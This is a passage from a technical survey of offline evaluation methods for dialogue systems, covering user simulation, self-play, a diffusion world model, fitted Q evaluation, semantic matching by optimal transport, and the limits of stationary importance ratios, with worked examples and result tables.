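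An analyst can avoid estimating ratios by modeling how users react, what rating each reply leads to, or which replies have similar meanings. None of these approaches requires propensities or a model of the behavior policy, but each needs some other assumption instead.

### Simulating the user

Importance weighting works because the user's probabilities cancel. Simulation does the reverse and models the user. The analyst fits a model $\hat p$ of user messages, lets the target system talk to it, and averages the resulting scores:

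$$\hat V_{\mathrm{sim}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\hat R(\tau_m), \qquad \tau_m \text{ generated by } \pi \text{ and } \hat p.$$

Here $\hat R$ scores a finished session. The method does not need the behavior policy, because it uses the logged replies only as the messages users responded to. It instead assumes that the simulated user reacts to the target system as people would, even when the system says things that are rare in the log.

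A user model that is too cooperative breaks this assumption. In the clarifying-question example, suppose 90% of users answer the question and give a rating of 1, while 10% hang up and give a 0, for a mean of 0.9. If the simulated user always answers, the estimate for the target policy rises from 0.80 to 0.88. The error grows with how often a system asks questions, so the simulation would also favor systems that ask too many.

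Self-play, in which a program plays against itself, comes from games such as Go. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), a survey, notes that it needs adapting for dialogue because the two speakers often have different roles. Wei, Le and colleagues (2018), in *AirDialogue*, trained a separate model for each role on the flight-booking corpus they had collected. The customer model's input is a goal and travel restrictions. The agent model's input is 30 flights and whether the customer already has a reservation. At the end, the agent submits a name, a flight and an action such as "booked", and a program with access to both sides' information scores the result from 0 to 1, so no human rating is necessary.

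Given histories from human conversations, the models predicted the correct name, flight and action every time. When the two models had to hold the conversation themselves, they scored only 0.14, compared with 0.94 for pairs of people. Further training, in which the models talked to each other and learned from the score, raised their score to 0.22. Good performance on logged histories is therefore weak evidence of how a system will handle a conversation of its own.

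But a self-play score depends on both the agent and the customer model. The agent may fail because the customer model never mentions its budget, and joint training may raise the score by fitting the two models to each other. *Context-Aware Language Modeling for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) reports that a new customer model for the same task raised the success of earlier flight-booking agents, sometimes by more than 8% over the published figures.

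People may also be harder partners than models. *Reference-Centric Models for Grounded Collaborative Dialogue* (2021) tested two agents in a cooperative game. Both did worse with people than with agent partners, but the agent that did better in self-play also did better with people. Self-play may rank systems correctly while overstating how well they do with people.

*Stop Training Against Soft Users* (October 2026) trains a dialogue system against a simulated user that changes during training, and checks parts of the simulation against human judgment. Human annotators agreed with an LLM on whether a user's response was rational in about 91% of turns. This suggests that the LLM's labels are sensible, but not that real users would have responded the same way. The paper leaves evaluation with real users to future work.

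### A chatbot that talks to itself

In casual conversation the two speakers have similar roles, so a chatbot can play both. Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, used conversations generated this way to predict human ratings. They wanted to score whole conversations because judging single replies misses some common faults. For instance, one of their bots kept repeating "I'm sorry", which is a reasonable answer to an insult when judged on its own.

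Their method has four steps:

1. People chat with several bots for at least three turns and rate each conversation on a seven-point scale.
2. A program computes features of these conversations, such as emotional tone, similarity in meaning between consecutive messages, laughter, questions and message length.
3. A linear regression learns to predict the quality rating from the features. It leaves out all conversations with the bot under evaluation.
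4. That bot holds 100 ten-turn conversations with itself, receiving each of its replies as the next user message. The regression scores these conversations, and the average is the bot's estimated quality.

The researchers collected 565 ratings of 12 bots. The estimated scores correlated above 0.7 with the bots' mean quality ratings, while earlier automatic measures stayed below 0.5. With only 12 bots, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The bots were also similar to one another, because they were built from only three architectures and two sets of training text.

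The method uses the old conversations only to fit the regression, so it needs no propensities. It assumes instead that features that predict ratings when a person talks to a bot also predict them when the bot talks to itself. This is questionable because in self-play the bot sets the tone for both sides. Better-rated bots tended to write longer and more positive messages in self-play, but a developer could train a bot to do that without making it more pleasant to talk to. Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution against training a bot directly on the score, and suggest that anyone who does so use a separate model or a fixed copy of the bot as its partner.

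They also suggest that self-play may work well because it keeps the conversation close to the bot's training text, which makes the features more meaningful. But this also means the bot isn't tested on the unfamiliar messages that real users would send.

### A diffusion model of the environment

The diffusion approach simulates websites, text games and search tools instead of people. Its method, called ADWM, learns from the log how the environment responds to an agent's actions. An "observation" is the text that the environment returns, which corresponds to a user message in dialogue. A simulated episode proceeds as follows:

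1. An encoder turns the current observation into 64 numbers.
2. A small network converts these numbers into eight vectors, which the target LLM reads in place of words. The LLM then writes an action.
3. A diffusion model generates the 64 numbers for the next observation. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in 50 stages, taking the history and the action into account.
4. Two more networks predict the reward and whether the episode is over. If it is not, the process returns to the second step.

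The estimate is the average over 32 or 64 such episodes. A language model in the same role would generate each observation token by token, so an early mistake would affect every later token. The diffusion model generates the whole observation at once, though its mistakes can still carry over from one step of the episode to the next.

ADWM also steers the third step toward observations after which the target LLM's later actions are more probable. The theoretical argument for this guidance contains an error. It starts from the importance-sampling identity $P_\pi(\tau) = P_\beta(\tau)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid h_t)/\beta(a_t\mid h_t)$. Since $\beta$ is unknown, the argument drops it and uses

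$$q(\tau) \propto P_\beta(\tau)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid h_t).$$

The paper claims that this equals $P_\pi(\tau)$ if the model of the log is exact. But $P_\beta(\tau)$ already contains the behavior policy's probability of every action, so $q$ multiplies the two policies' action probabilities. If the behavior policy asks a clarifying question with probability 0.9 and the target policy with probability 0.8, then $q$ gives asking a probability of $0.72/(0.72+0.02) \approx 0.97$.

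ADWM avoids this distortion because the target LLM chooses the actions. The guidance still changes the environment's responses, which should depend only on what has happened so far. It would have no effect with the correct ratios and full coverage, because the expected product of future ratios is 1 whatever the next observation is, but without $\beta$ it generally does. In a conversation, it would make simulated users more likely to say things that the target system can readily answer.

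The stated reason for dropping $\beta$ is to keep simulated episodes close to the log. The guidance seems to help. Without it, the correlation between estimated and true rankings fell from 0.90 to 0.30 on WebShop, a simulated online store, though this result comes from a single run.

The main experiment used six configurations across four benchmarks. For each target LLM, the researchers created five versions that took 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their actions at random. They ran every version in the real environment to get the true ranking, then compared it with the estimated one. The baselines that needed propensities received the behavior LLM's actual token probabilities.

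| Method | Mean rank correlation | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| ADWM | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Self-normalized importance sampling | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Direct method | −0.07 | −0.45 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Ordinary importance sampling | −0.61 | −0.90 |

These averages overstate the evidence. In five of the six configurations, the methods rank only five versions of one LLM, which differ only in how randomly they act. In one of these, the 95% interval for ADWM's correlation runs from −0.91 to 1.00. Self-normalized importance sampling matched ADWM on two configurations and beat it on a third, which the researchers attribute to ties among weights too small for the computer to represent. ADWM reached a correlation of 0.81 on the most informative configuration, which includes versions of two differently trained LLMs, while no other method exceeded 0.13.

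On WebShop, it is also unclear what information the target LLM gets from the simulated pages. In a test, the eight vectors identified the right page among eight candidates only about 10% of the time, slightly below chance, yet ADWM's rank correlation was 0.90. The ranking may reflect how random the actions were more than how well ADWM simulated the store.

ADWM can't evaluate a model available only through a text interface, because it must feed vectors into the target LLM and compute gradients through it. The experiments measured only rankings, so they don't show whether ADWM could predict an average rating. Customers on a help line also don't follow fixed rules the way a store's website does.

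### Predicting the final rating

An analyst can avoid simulating users' words by predicting only the rating to which a reply will lead. Let $Q(h,a)$ be the expected final rating if the agent gives reply $a$ after history $h$ and the target policy writes every later reply. Fitted Q evaluation learns this function by repeated regression. For each logged turn, it computes a number to predict:

$$y_t = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } t \text{ is the last turn,}\\ \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h_{t+1})}\bigl[Q_k(h_{t+1},a')\bigr] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

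Here $Q_k$ is the current model, and the analyst estimates the average by sampling the target policy's replies to the next logged history. The next model is the one that best predicts these numbers:

$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_f \sum_{\text{logged turns}} \bigl(f(h_t,a_t)-y_t\bigr)^2.$$

After enough passes, the value estimate is the average of $Q$ over logged opening messages and the target policy's replies to them.

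The two-step version of the clarifying-question example shows how this works. Starting from zero everywhere, exact regressions give:

| | Question | Immediate answer | Answer after clarification | Empty reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 pass | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| After 2 passes | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The average of these predictions over the target policy's first replies is again 0.80. Each pass moves the rating back one turn, so a ten-turn session needs ten passes.

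The method doesn't need propensities because each regression predicts the outcome given the logged reply. The probability that the agent would choose a reply affects how much data there is about it, but not its expected outcome. The method instead needs the model to predict accurately for the replies that the target policy would give.

Errors made at later turns spread backward too. Let $e(h,a)$ be the amount by which the final model's prediction exceeds the number it should have matched, with no sampling noise in that number. The error in the estimated value is then

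$$\hat V - V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T} e(h_t,a_t)\Bigr].$$

The errors add up across turns instead of multiplying, which is an advantage over products of ratios. If the model overestimates by 0.02 at every turn, the estimate for ten-turn sessions is 0.20 too high.

However, this formula averages over the target policy's sessions, while the regression minimizes errors over the logged ones. Suppose the behavior policy asks a clarifying question in 5% of sessions, the target policy asks one in 80%, and the model overestimates the rating after a question by 0.1. The average error over logged opening replies is then 0.005, but the error in the target policy's estimated value is 0.08. The second error is larger by a factor of 16, the ratio of 0.8 to 0.05, even though the formula doesn't include that ratio.

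The model must also be able to represent the numbers it has to match at every pass, not just the final answer, a condition called Bellman completeness. If the predictions in the two-step example could depend only on the turn number, they would converge to 0.65 at both turns, and the estimate for every target policy would be 0.65 too. The direct method in the ADWM comparison had a similar flaw. It predicted value from the state without accounting for the target policy's actions, so it gave all five versions of a target LLM the same value.

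Fitted Q evaluation had a rank correlation of 0.82 on one configuration of ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and at most 0.12 on the others. Episodes in that log were rewarded only for success, and only about 9 of the 256 succeeded. Sparse final rewards are therefore unlikely to explain all of the method's failures elsewhere, but each ranking covered only five policies, so the good result could be luck.

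### Matching replies by meaning

OTROPE, the method of Xiang and colleagues, starts with an automatic judge, a language model that scores replies. The analyst has $n$ old replies with human scores and $N$ replies from the target system without human scores. Averaging the judge's scores for the target's replies is easy, but the judge's scores can be wrong. Comparing its scores with the human scores on the old replies reveals some of these errors.

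Let $z_i$ be a prompt with an old reply, $g_i$ its human score, $\tilde z_j$ a prompt with a target reply, and $\hat g$ the judge. The doubly robust estimator corrects the judge's average with importance-weighted errors:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}} = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N \hat g(\tilde z_j) + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\beta(y_i\mid x_i)}\bigl(g_i-\hat g(z_i)\bigr),$$

where $x_i$ is the prompt and $y_i$ the old reply. OTROPE keeps this structure but replaces the ratios with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1:

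$$\hat V_{\mathrm{OTROPE}} = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N \hat g(\tilde z_j) + \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\bigl(g_i-\hat g(z_i)\bigr).$$

To find the weights, OTROPE represents every prompt and reply as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then solves an optimal transport problem, which looks for the cheapest way to move weight from one set of points to another:

$$\min_{w,\,\Gamma\ge0}\;\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}\,c(z_i,\tilde z_j) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j \Gamma_{ij}=w_i,\quad \sum_i\Gamma_{ij}=\frac1N.$$

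The cost $c$ is the distance between two embeddings, and $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the weight moved between old reply $i$ and target reply $j$. Because the $w_i$ are free to vary, the optimal plan matches each target reply to its nearest old reply. An old reply's weight is the share of target replies matched to it. In practice, Xiang and colleagues add a smoothing term that makes the matches less sharp.

In the clarifying-question example, suppose the judge scores questions 0.7 and immediate answers 0.6, while people give them 0.9 and 0.4. The judge's average for the target policy is $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.68$. People score questions 0.2 higher than the judge does and immediate answers 0.2 lower, and these differences average to zero over the log. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) adds this unweighted average to the judge's score, so its estimate is still 0.68. OTROPE matches 80% of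 the target's replies to logged questions and the other 20% to logged immediate answers, so its correction is $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.12$ and its estimate is 0.80.

The doubly robust estimator also gives 0.80 if there are only two possible replies. But in free text, the target system is unlikely to phrase its questions exactly as the old one did, so most of the ratios are close to zero and a few are enormous. Xiang and colleagues show that the correction then usually almost disappears, leaving the judge's error, while the rare large ratios cause high variance.

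### When semantic matching is valid

OTROPE's estimate converges on the true value as both samples grow if two conditions hold. First, the old replies must cover the region of the embedding space that the target's replies occupy, and both must stay within a bounded region. The old replies therefore need to cover the target's meanings, but not its exact wordings. Second, the judge's error must depend only on the embedding and change gradually across it, so that replies with similar embeddings have similar errors. OTROPE relies on this smoothness instead of propensities.

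The smoothness condition can fail when a small change in wording reverses the meaning. "Your refund is approved" and "Your refund is not approved" may have similar embeddings, and ADWM trains its own encoder partly because of such negations. OTROPE is less vulnerable than a method that matches ratings directly, because it only needs the judge's errors to be similar for the two replies, and a competent judge will detect the "not".

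If the old system never asked a clarifying question, the nearest old reply to every question would be an immediate answer. OTROPE would then apply a correction of −0.2 and return 0.48, which is further from the true value of 0.80 than the judge's uncorrected estimate of 0.68. An analyst could look for unusually distant matches as a warning sign.

With a further condition, that enough old replies lie near every possible target reply, Xiang and colleagues bound the size of the error by

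$$O_p\bigl(N^{-1/2}+n^{-1/d_0}+N^{-1/d}\bigr),$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the embedding and $d_0$ measures how many dimensions the old replies effectively fill. If $d_0$ is 10, halving the middle term takes 1,024 times as many human scores. The researchers therefore compress the embeddings before matching.

They also prove a form of double robustness. If the judge's largest error shrinks to zero, the estimate converges to the true value for any nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The condition on the error is demanding because the judge must become accurate on every possible reply.

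### Results on human preferences

Xiang and colleagues tested OTROPE on two datasets of human preferences, RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena. They defined a system's value as the share of comparisons in which people preferred its reply to another model's. They used small language models, each with fewer than 15 billion parameters, as judges and combined their verdicts by weighting or majority vote. No likelihoods were available, so the importance-sampling and doubly robust baselines used ratios from a classifier. The table gives the mean absolute error over ten repetitions with weighted verdicts.

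| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and humans | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.263 | 0.273 | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| Doubly robust | 0.129 | 0.125 | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| PPI | 0.105 | 0.139 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| OTROPE | 0.071 | 0.103 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| One large judge, uncorrected | 0.164 | 0.159 | 0.153 | 0.228 |

OTROPE had the lowest error in every column and when the judges voted. Correcting small judges with human scores therefore worked better than relying on DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger judge with 671 billion parameters. OTROPE's advantage is clearest on Chatbot Arena (the last two columns). On RewardBench 2, its error varied much more between repetitions than the other methods' did, and its lead for Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone could be due to chance.

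Matching by meaning did not work well by itself. For the mixture of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and humans, applying the transport weights directly to human scores gave an error of 0.258, about the same as importance sampling. The judges alone had an error of 0.256. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.071, probably because the judges' errors vary less from reply to reply than the human scores do.

The researchers also replaced the embeddings with simple word and phrase counts. With majority voting, OTROPE's error for GPT-4 rose from 0.029 to 0.114, slightly worse than the doubly robust estimator's 0.105. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, OTROPE's error fell from 0.013 to 0.007. An analyst without human scores for the target's replies would not know whether embeddings or counts gave the more accurate estimate.

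These results concern single replies. OTROPE needs a human score for each old reply, whereas a conversation log usually has one rating for the whole session. It also compares replies given to fixed prompts, so it does not model how users react in later turns. A bot that repeats a suitable apology at every turn could still get a good score. Xiang and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

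## Whether a stationary ratio escapes the growth of weights with conversation length

A session's importance weight is a product of one factor per reply, so the weights become more uneven as conversations get longer. A stationary ratio compares how often two policies reach a single turn, without multiplying factors across replies. Whether this avoids the growth in dialogue depends on what counts as the same turn.

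### How quickly the weights become uneven

In the clarifying-question example, the importance ratios of 1.6 and 0.4 have a mean square of 1.36. If the agent faces the same choice at every turn and decides independently each time, the mean squared weight after $T$ turns is $1.36^T$. Since the weights average 1, the effective sample size is approximately the number of sessions divided by this figure. The table gives the results for 2,400 sessions, the size of the flight-booking data that Jiang and colleagues collected.

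| Turns | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 1,765 |
| 5 | 4.65 | 516 |
| 10 | 21.6 | 111 |
| 20 | 468.6 | 5 |

The log contains few sessions that resemble the target policy's. Over 20 turns, the target policy asks at least 16 questions in 63% of sessions. The behavior policy does so in only 0.6%, or about 14 of the 2,400 logged sessions. Those 14 sessions carry 63% of the total weight on average. A session with ten questions, the most common number in the log, has a weight of about 0.01.

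Chen and colleagues give the same power law for any process with independent steps. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, prove more generally that, under standard conditions on the process, the variance of ordinary importance sampling grows at least exponentially with length whenever the two policies differ. Bossens and Thomas (2022), in *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*, note that the variance is still exponential in the number of steps with self-normalization.

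### With full histories, the stationary ratio is the same product

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* uses the stationary ratio to counter this growth. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill show that, when the ratios are exact, this approach can reduce the growth of the variance from exponential to $T^2$. Their result requires the stationary ratio to stay below a fixed limit however long the process runs.

A conversation whose state is the full history has no such limit. The history records every earlier message, so a session can reach it in only one way. For a log from a single behavior policy $\beta$, the visitation frequencies in ENIGMA's padded process give

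$$\zeta(h_t,a_t) = \frac{\frac{1}{T_{\max}}\,p(u_0)\left[\prod_{s<t}\pi(a_s\mid h_s)\,p(u_s\mid h_s,a_s)\right]\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\frac{1}{T_{\max}}\,p(u_0)\left[\prod_{s<t}\beta(a_s\mid h_s)\,p(u_s\mid h_s,a_s)\right]\beta(a_t\mid h_t)} = \prod_{s\le t}\frac{\pi(a_s\mid h_s)}{\beta(a_s\mid h_s)}.$$

The padded length and the user's probabilities cancel, leaving the product of importance ratios up to turn $t$. At the last turn, this product equals the session's importance weight $w(\tau)$. In the 20-turn example, the mean square of the exact stationary ratio is therefore also 468.6.

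A lemma by Liu, Bacon and Brunskill explains why the two ratios differ in other applications. Write $w_t$ for the product of the first $t$ importance ratios. The ratio of visitation frequencies at step $t$ is then

$$\zeta_t(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\beta\left[\,w_t \mid s_t=s,\; a_t=a\,\right],$$

the average of the product over all the ways of reaching that state and action. A robot can reach the same spot by thousands of routes, some with large products and some with small ones, and averaging evens them out. With full histories there is only one route to average over.

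Switching to another kind of estimator doesn't remove the problem either. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, study processes in which the state is the full history and the only reward comes at the end. They prove that, with no prior knowledge linking different histories, the variance of any unbiased estimator from $n$ sessions is at least

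$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{T+1}\mathbb{E}_\beta\left[\,w_{t-1}^2\;\mathrm{Var}\bigl(V(h_t)\mid h_{t-1},a_{t-1}\bigr)\right].$$

Here $V(h_t)$ is the expected rating under the target policy after history $h_t$, and the last term covers the variation in the rating itself. Suppose ratings are on a scale from 0 to 1, and those from users who had exactly the same conversation have a standard deviation of 0.3. With 2,400 sessions, that variation alone makes the standard error at least 0.03 for ten turns and 0.13 for 20. An estimator can do better only by accepting bias or by assuming something about how histories are related. Jiang and Li caution that every such assumption makes the estimate less credible.

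### Why padding does not help

According to Chen and colleagues, a stationary ratio can replace the product only if the process is stationary and only long-run averages matter. A conversation ends, however, and its rating applies to the whole conversation. ENIGMA formally satisfies the conditions by padding conversations so that a new session starts after every $T_{\max}$ steps. The long-run average then covers many sessions, so the ratio no longer depends on earlier sessions. It still depends on earlier turns of the same session, whose importance ratios all remain in the product.

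In effect, the padded process has a separate set of ratios for each position in the conversation. *From Cumulative Weights to Marginal Density Ratios* (Ke, Cui and colleagues, 2026) does this explicitly for medical records with a limited follow-up period, estimating a different ratio for each treatment strategy and each follow-up interval. It avoids the long product of weights by comparing patients' current states without regard to how the patients reached them. In dialogue, a summary of the conversation would take the place of the patient's current state.

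### Treating different histories as alike

ENIGMA does not use an explicit summary, but its encoder has a similar effect because histories with similar vectors get similar weights, even if their exact ratios differ greatly. The encoder cannot change the exact ratios, so any gain must come from this sharing of weights.

Without such sharing, no weights satisfy both the flow equation and the normalization constraint on a log of free text. Suppose the networks could treat every logged pair separately, and no sampled target reply ever matched a logged one. The flow equation sets the weight of each logged pair according to how often the target policy arrives there. In these samples it never does, so every weight would have to be zero, but the normalization constraint requires the weights to average 1.

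The effect of sharing is easiest to calculate when a model sorts histories into groups and treats those in each group as identical. The exact ratio for a group is the average of $w_t$ over its members. Pavse and Hanna (2022), in *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction*, prove that merging states in this way never increases the variance of the ratios. In one of their examples, two equivalent states have ratios of about 0 and 100, and the merged state has a ratio of 1.

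Less variable weights can give a more variable estimate. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill construct a two-step process in which the estimate has a variance of 0.23 with ordinary importance sampling and 0.32 with exact visitation ratios. The increase comes from correlations between the weighted rewards at different steps, so it cannot happen when the only reward is a single rating at the end. Xie, He and colleagues show that if this final reward depends only on the group, merging removes the variance of the weights within each group without adding any other variance.

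How much this helps depends on what the rating depends on. In the 20-turn example, the exact merged ratios at the last turn give:

| What the rating depends on | Mean squared ratio after merging | Effective sample size of 2,400 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| The full sequence of choices | 468.6 | 5 |
| The number of questions | 468.6 | 5 |
| Whether at least half the replies are questions | 1.70 | 1,413 |
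| Only the last reply | 1.36 | 1,765 |

Merging sessions with the same number of questions doesn't make the weights more even, because those sessions already have the same weight. A model can discard most of the detail in a conversation and still have very uneven weights.

The table also assumes that the analyst knows the merged ratios. Averaging the full-session weights within each group is not enough, because if all sessions in a group have the same rating, giving each of them the group's average weight doesn't change the estimate. Ke and colleagues also warn that a lower variance of the exact ratios doesn't guarantee a more precise estimate from a finite sample. To make the estimate more precise, the model must merge histories at every turn and pass weight from group to group through the flow equation, as DICE methods can, so that the long products never arise.

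### When merging is harmless and when it is not

Pavse and Hanna give three conditions under which a DICE method recovers the correct merged ratios and the correct value. For any two histories in the same group:

- the same reply earns the same reward;
- the same reply leads to each of the next groups with the same probability;
- the target policy gives every reply the same probability.

The behavior policy may treat the two merged histories differently. In flight booking, merging a history where the customer gave the date first with one where they gave the destination first is probably harmless. Ignoring whether the agent has already apologized three times is riskier.

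The second condition is the easiest to overlook, because the reward comes only at the end and a difference may have no visible effect for many turns. In a booking, for example, the agent's first reply may either mention that the fare is non-refundable or leave this out. The customer answers "fine" in both cases, and the agent then asks about seats. Customers who were told about the restriction choose a seat and later rate the session 0.9. The others discover it on the payment page, complain and rate the session 0.3. The agent mentions the restriction in 50% of sessions under the behavior policy and 90% under the target policy, and the two policies are otherwise identical.

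The target policy's value is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.84$, and the log's mean rating is 0.60. With full histories, the weights are 1.8 and 0.2, and the estimate is 0.84. Suppose instead that the model treats all histories before the seat question as alike because their latest messages are the same. The merged ratio at that turn is 1, which is correct for the group as a whole. But half of the logged customers in the group will complain, compared with 10% under the target policy. The flow equation passes a weight of 1 to customers who will complain and to those who won't, so the estimate is 0.60. The complaint is visible in the final history, but merging the earlier histories has already discarded the information that the target policy would have caused fewer complaints.

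If the first choice had been between "Hello" and "Hi there", with the same probabilities and no effect on customers, the same merging would have been right and would have cut the mean squared weight by a factor of $0.5 \times 1.8^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 1.64$. The two cases differ only in how customers react. Pretraining teaches an encoder which texts are similar, but that is not always a good guide to which differences matter to customers. ENIGMA's encoder reads the whole history, so it could learn to retain the fare remark, but its training objective doesn't directly reward this. The objective uses the ratings only in an optional term, and a critic that shares the encoder may miss the same distinction.

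Pavse and Hanna concede that the second and third conditions are hard to check in practice, but they report accurate estimates in simulations where the conditions may not hold. In one task, the state of an ant-like robot has 29 numbers, but the reward depends only on reaching a certain place, so the researchers could reduce the state to the robot's two coordinates. In a dialogue, nobody can list the features that determine a customer's rating. Ke and colleagues set similar conditions for replacing a patient's history with a current state. The state must retain whatever predicts the outcome and the patient's later states, and the observed patients must cover the states that the target strategy would produce. A booking summary with only the destination, date and budget would not meet these conditions because it omits the remark about the fare.

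### Dropping ratios instead of merging histories

An analyst who has propensities, true or fitted, can make a similar simplification openly. Bossens and Thomas leave out the importance ratios at states where the choice of action hardly matters. Let $A$ be the product of the ratios they drop and $B$ the product of those they keep. Since $A$ averages 1, the target policy's value is

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\beta[B R] + \mathrm{Cov}_\beta(A,\, B R),$$

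where $R$ is the rating. The estimator averages $BR$, so the covariance is the amount by which it falls short. In the fare example, dropping the first turn's ratio leaves a covariance of $0.84 - 0.60 = 0.24$, the same error as before.

Only the turns the analyst keeps contribute to the growth. If four of the 20 choices matter, the mean squared weight is $1.36^4 \approx 3.4$, and 2,400 sessions give an effective sample size of about 700. Bossens and Thomas suggest choosing which states to drop either by estimating the covariance from the log or by fitting a model of the process and looking for states where all actions have nearly the same value. Estimating the covariance requires the average of $ABR$, which is ordinary importance sampling with all its variance, so this test is least reliable for long conversations. The second method depends on the model. Still, the analyst can list the dropped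 turns and ask someone who knows the service whether they matter, which isn't possible with an encoder's vectors.

### Pooled logs that contain a similar policy

Defenders of DICE can reply that the growth calculation assumes a single behavior policy unlike the target, whereas many logs pool several systems. If system $k$ held a share $\rho_k$ of the sessions and $P_k$ is the probability of a history and reply under that system, then for any system $j$ in the pool

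$$\zeta(h_t,a_t) = \frac{P_\pi(h_t,a_t)}{\sum_k \rho_k P_k(h_t,a_t)} \le \frac{P_\pi(h_t,a_t)}{\rho_j P_j(h_t,a_t)} = \frac{1}{\rho_j}\prod_{s\le t}\frac{\pi(a_s\mid h_s)}{\beta_j(a_s\mid h_s)}.$$

The inequality holds because dropping the other systems from the denominator can only make it smaller. If system $j$ is the target policy, the product is 1 and the stationary ratio never exceeds $1/\rho_j$, however long the conversation is.

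Suppose the target policy held 10% of the 2,400 sessions in the 20-turn example, and the policy that asks half the time held the rest. No weight could then exceed 10. Because the weights average 1, the mean squared weight would also be at most 10, so the effective sample size would be at least 240 instead of 5. But the target policy itself held 240 sessions, and the analyst could simply have averaged the ratings from those.

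The bound is more useful when the log contains sessions from a system similar to the target. If the target's 240 sessions are replaced with sessions from a system that asks a question with probability 0.75 instead of 0.8, the mean squared ratio between the two policies is only 1.013 per turn, or 1.30 over 20 turns. Dividing by the system's 0.1 share of the log limits the mean squared weight in the whole log to 13.0, so the effective sample size is at least 184. The growth is still exponential, but too slow to matter at 20 turns. Free text is less favorable because two chatbots that seem similar to a reader may still assign quite different probabilities to the same sentence.

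An analyst who estimates the behavior policy can get the same bound. The exact stationary ratio for a pooled log equals the product of importance ratios with the pooled propensities in the denominators, so a model that estimates those propensities correctly from full histories gives equally moderate weights. The practical advantage of DICE is that the analyst doesn't have to fit this model, whose errors multiply over the turns.

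Jiang and colleagues chose their data with this limit in mind. They judged the human sellers in the flight-booking corpus too unlike the agents under evaluation, because the sellers almost always book the right ticket while the agents fail in many ways. So they evaluated each agent using people's conversations with the other 23 agents, which were trained similarly. In a separate test on casual conversation, they removed the sessions of agents similar to the target, and the estimates then agreed less closely with human ratings.

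## What the logs do not contain: missing replies, hidden causes and missing ratings

DICE methods do not need a model of the behavior policy, but logs of human agents can still be unsuitable for them. Jiang and colleagues set aside their 402,038 human conversations about flight bookings when they evaluated their agents because the sellers almost never failed, a problem that knowing or modeling the sellers' propensities would not have solved.

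### Mistakes that skilled agents do not make

A less skilled system's value depends largely on how often it fails and how customers rate those failures, but a log of only successful dialogues contains no ratings of failures.

Suppose a booking agent books the wrong ticket in 30% of sessions. Customers rate a right booking 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, so the agent's value is 0.66. If the sellers in the log never book the wrong ticket, every logged session has a rating of 0.9 and a weight of 0.7. Self-normalized importance sampling gives 0.90. Ordinary importance sampling gives 0.63, which is close to the true value only because it counts the missing sessions as zeros and customers rate wrong bookings near zero. Without further assumptions, the missing 30% could have any rating from 0 to 1, so the agent's value could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.93.

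The average weight of 0.7 would at least warn the analyst, but ENIGMA's normalization constraint removes this warning, just as self-normalization does.

If the sellers book the wrong ticket once in 1,000 sessions, coverage holds, but a log of 2,400 sessions would contain only two or three wrong bookings on average, each with a weight of 300, and would have a 9% chance of containing none. A log of 402,038 sessions would contain about 400, which might be enough if machines made the same mistakes as people, but they probably don't. A seller may pick the wrong date but is unlikely to forget the customer's budget halfway through or repeat the same question four times, so even a huge log would show little about how customers react to these mistakes.

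Behavior-agnostic methods are less suited to human-agent logs than claimed, because the human must still have done what the system would do, even though the analyst doesn't have to model the human. In their comparison of evaluation methods, Jiang and colleagues list the behavior policy for ENIGMA as a model, not a human. They also trained all 24 booking agents behind their log, so they had access to the policies that produced it. Their experiments therefore support the method for logs from similar programs, but don't test it on human-agent logs, where it seems to be needed most.

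Jiang and colleagues cite a learned scoring model by Lowe and co-authors (2017) as further evidence that similarity matters. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.37 when the log included replies from the system under evaluation, but at only 0.13 when it did not. Conversation length alone correlated with the ratings at 0.27. Jiang and colleagues therefore ask researchers to release more rated conversations between people and machines.

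### Causes that the transcript leaves out

Human agents also act on things that the transcript doesn't record, such as an account screen or a caller's tone of voice. If these things also affect the rating, their effect is mixed with the reply's effect in the log, a problem statisticians call confounding.

Suppose customers open with identical messages, but a human agent can see on the account screen whether the request is simple. The agent asks a clarifying question more often when it is:

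| Request | Share of customers | Agent asks a question | Rating, with or without a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 50% | 80% | 0.9 |
| Complicated | 50% | 20% | 0.3 |

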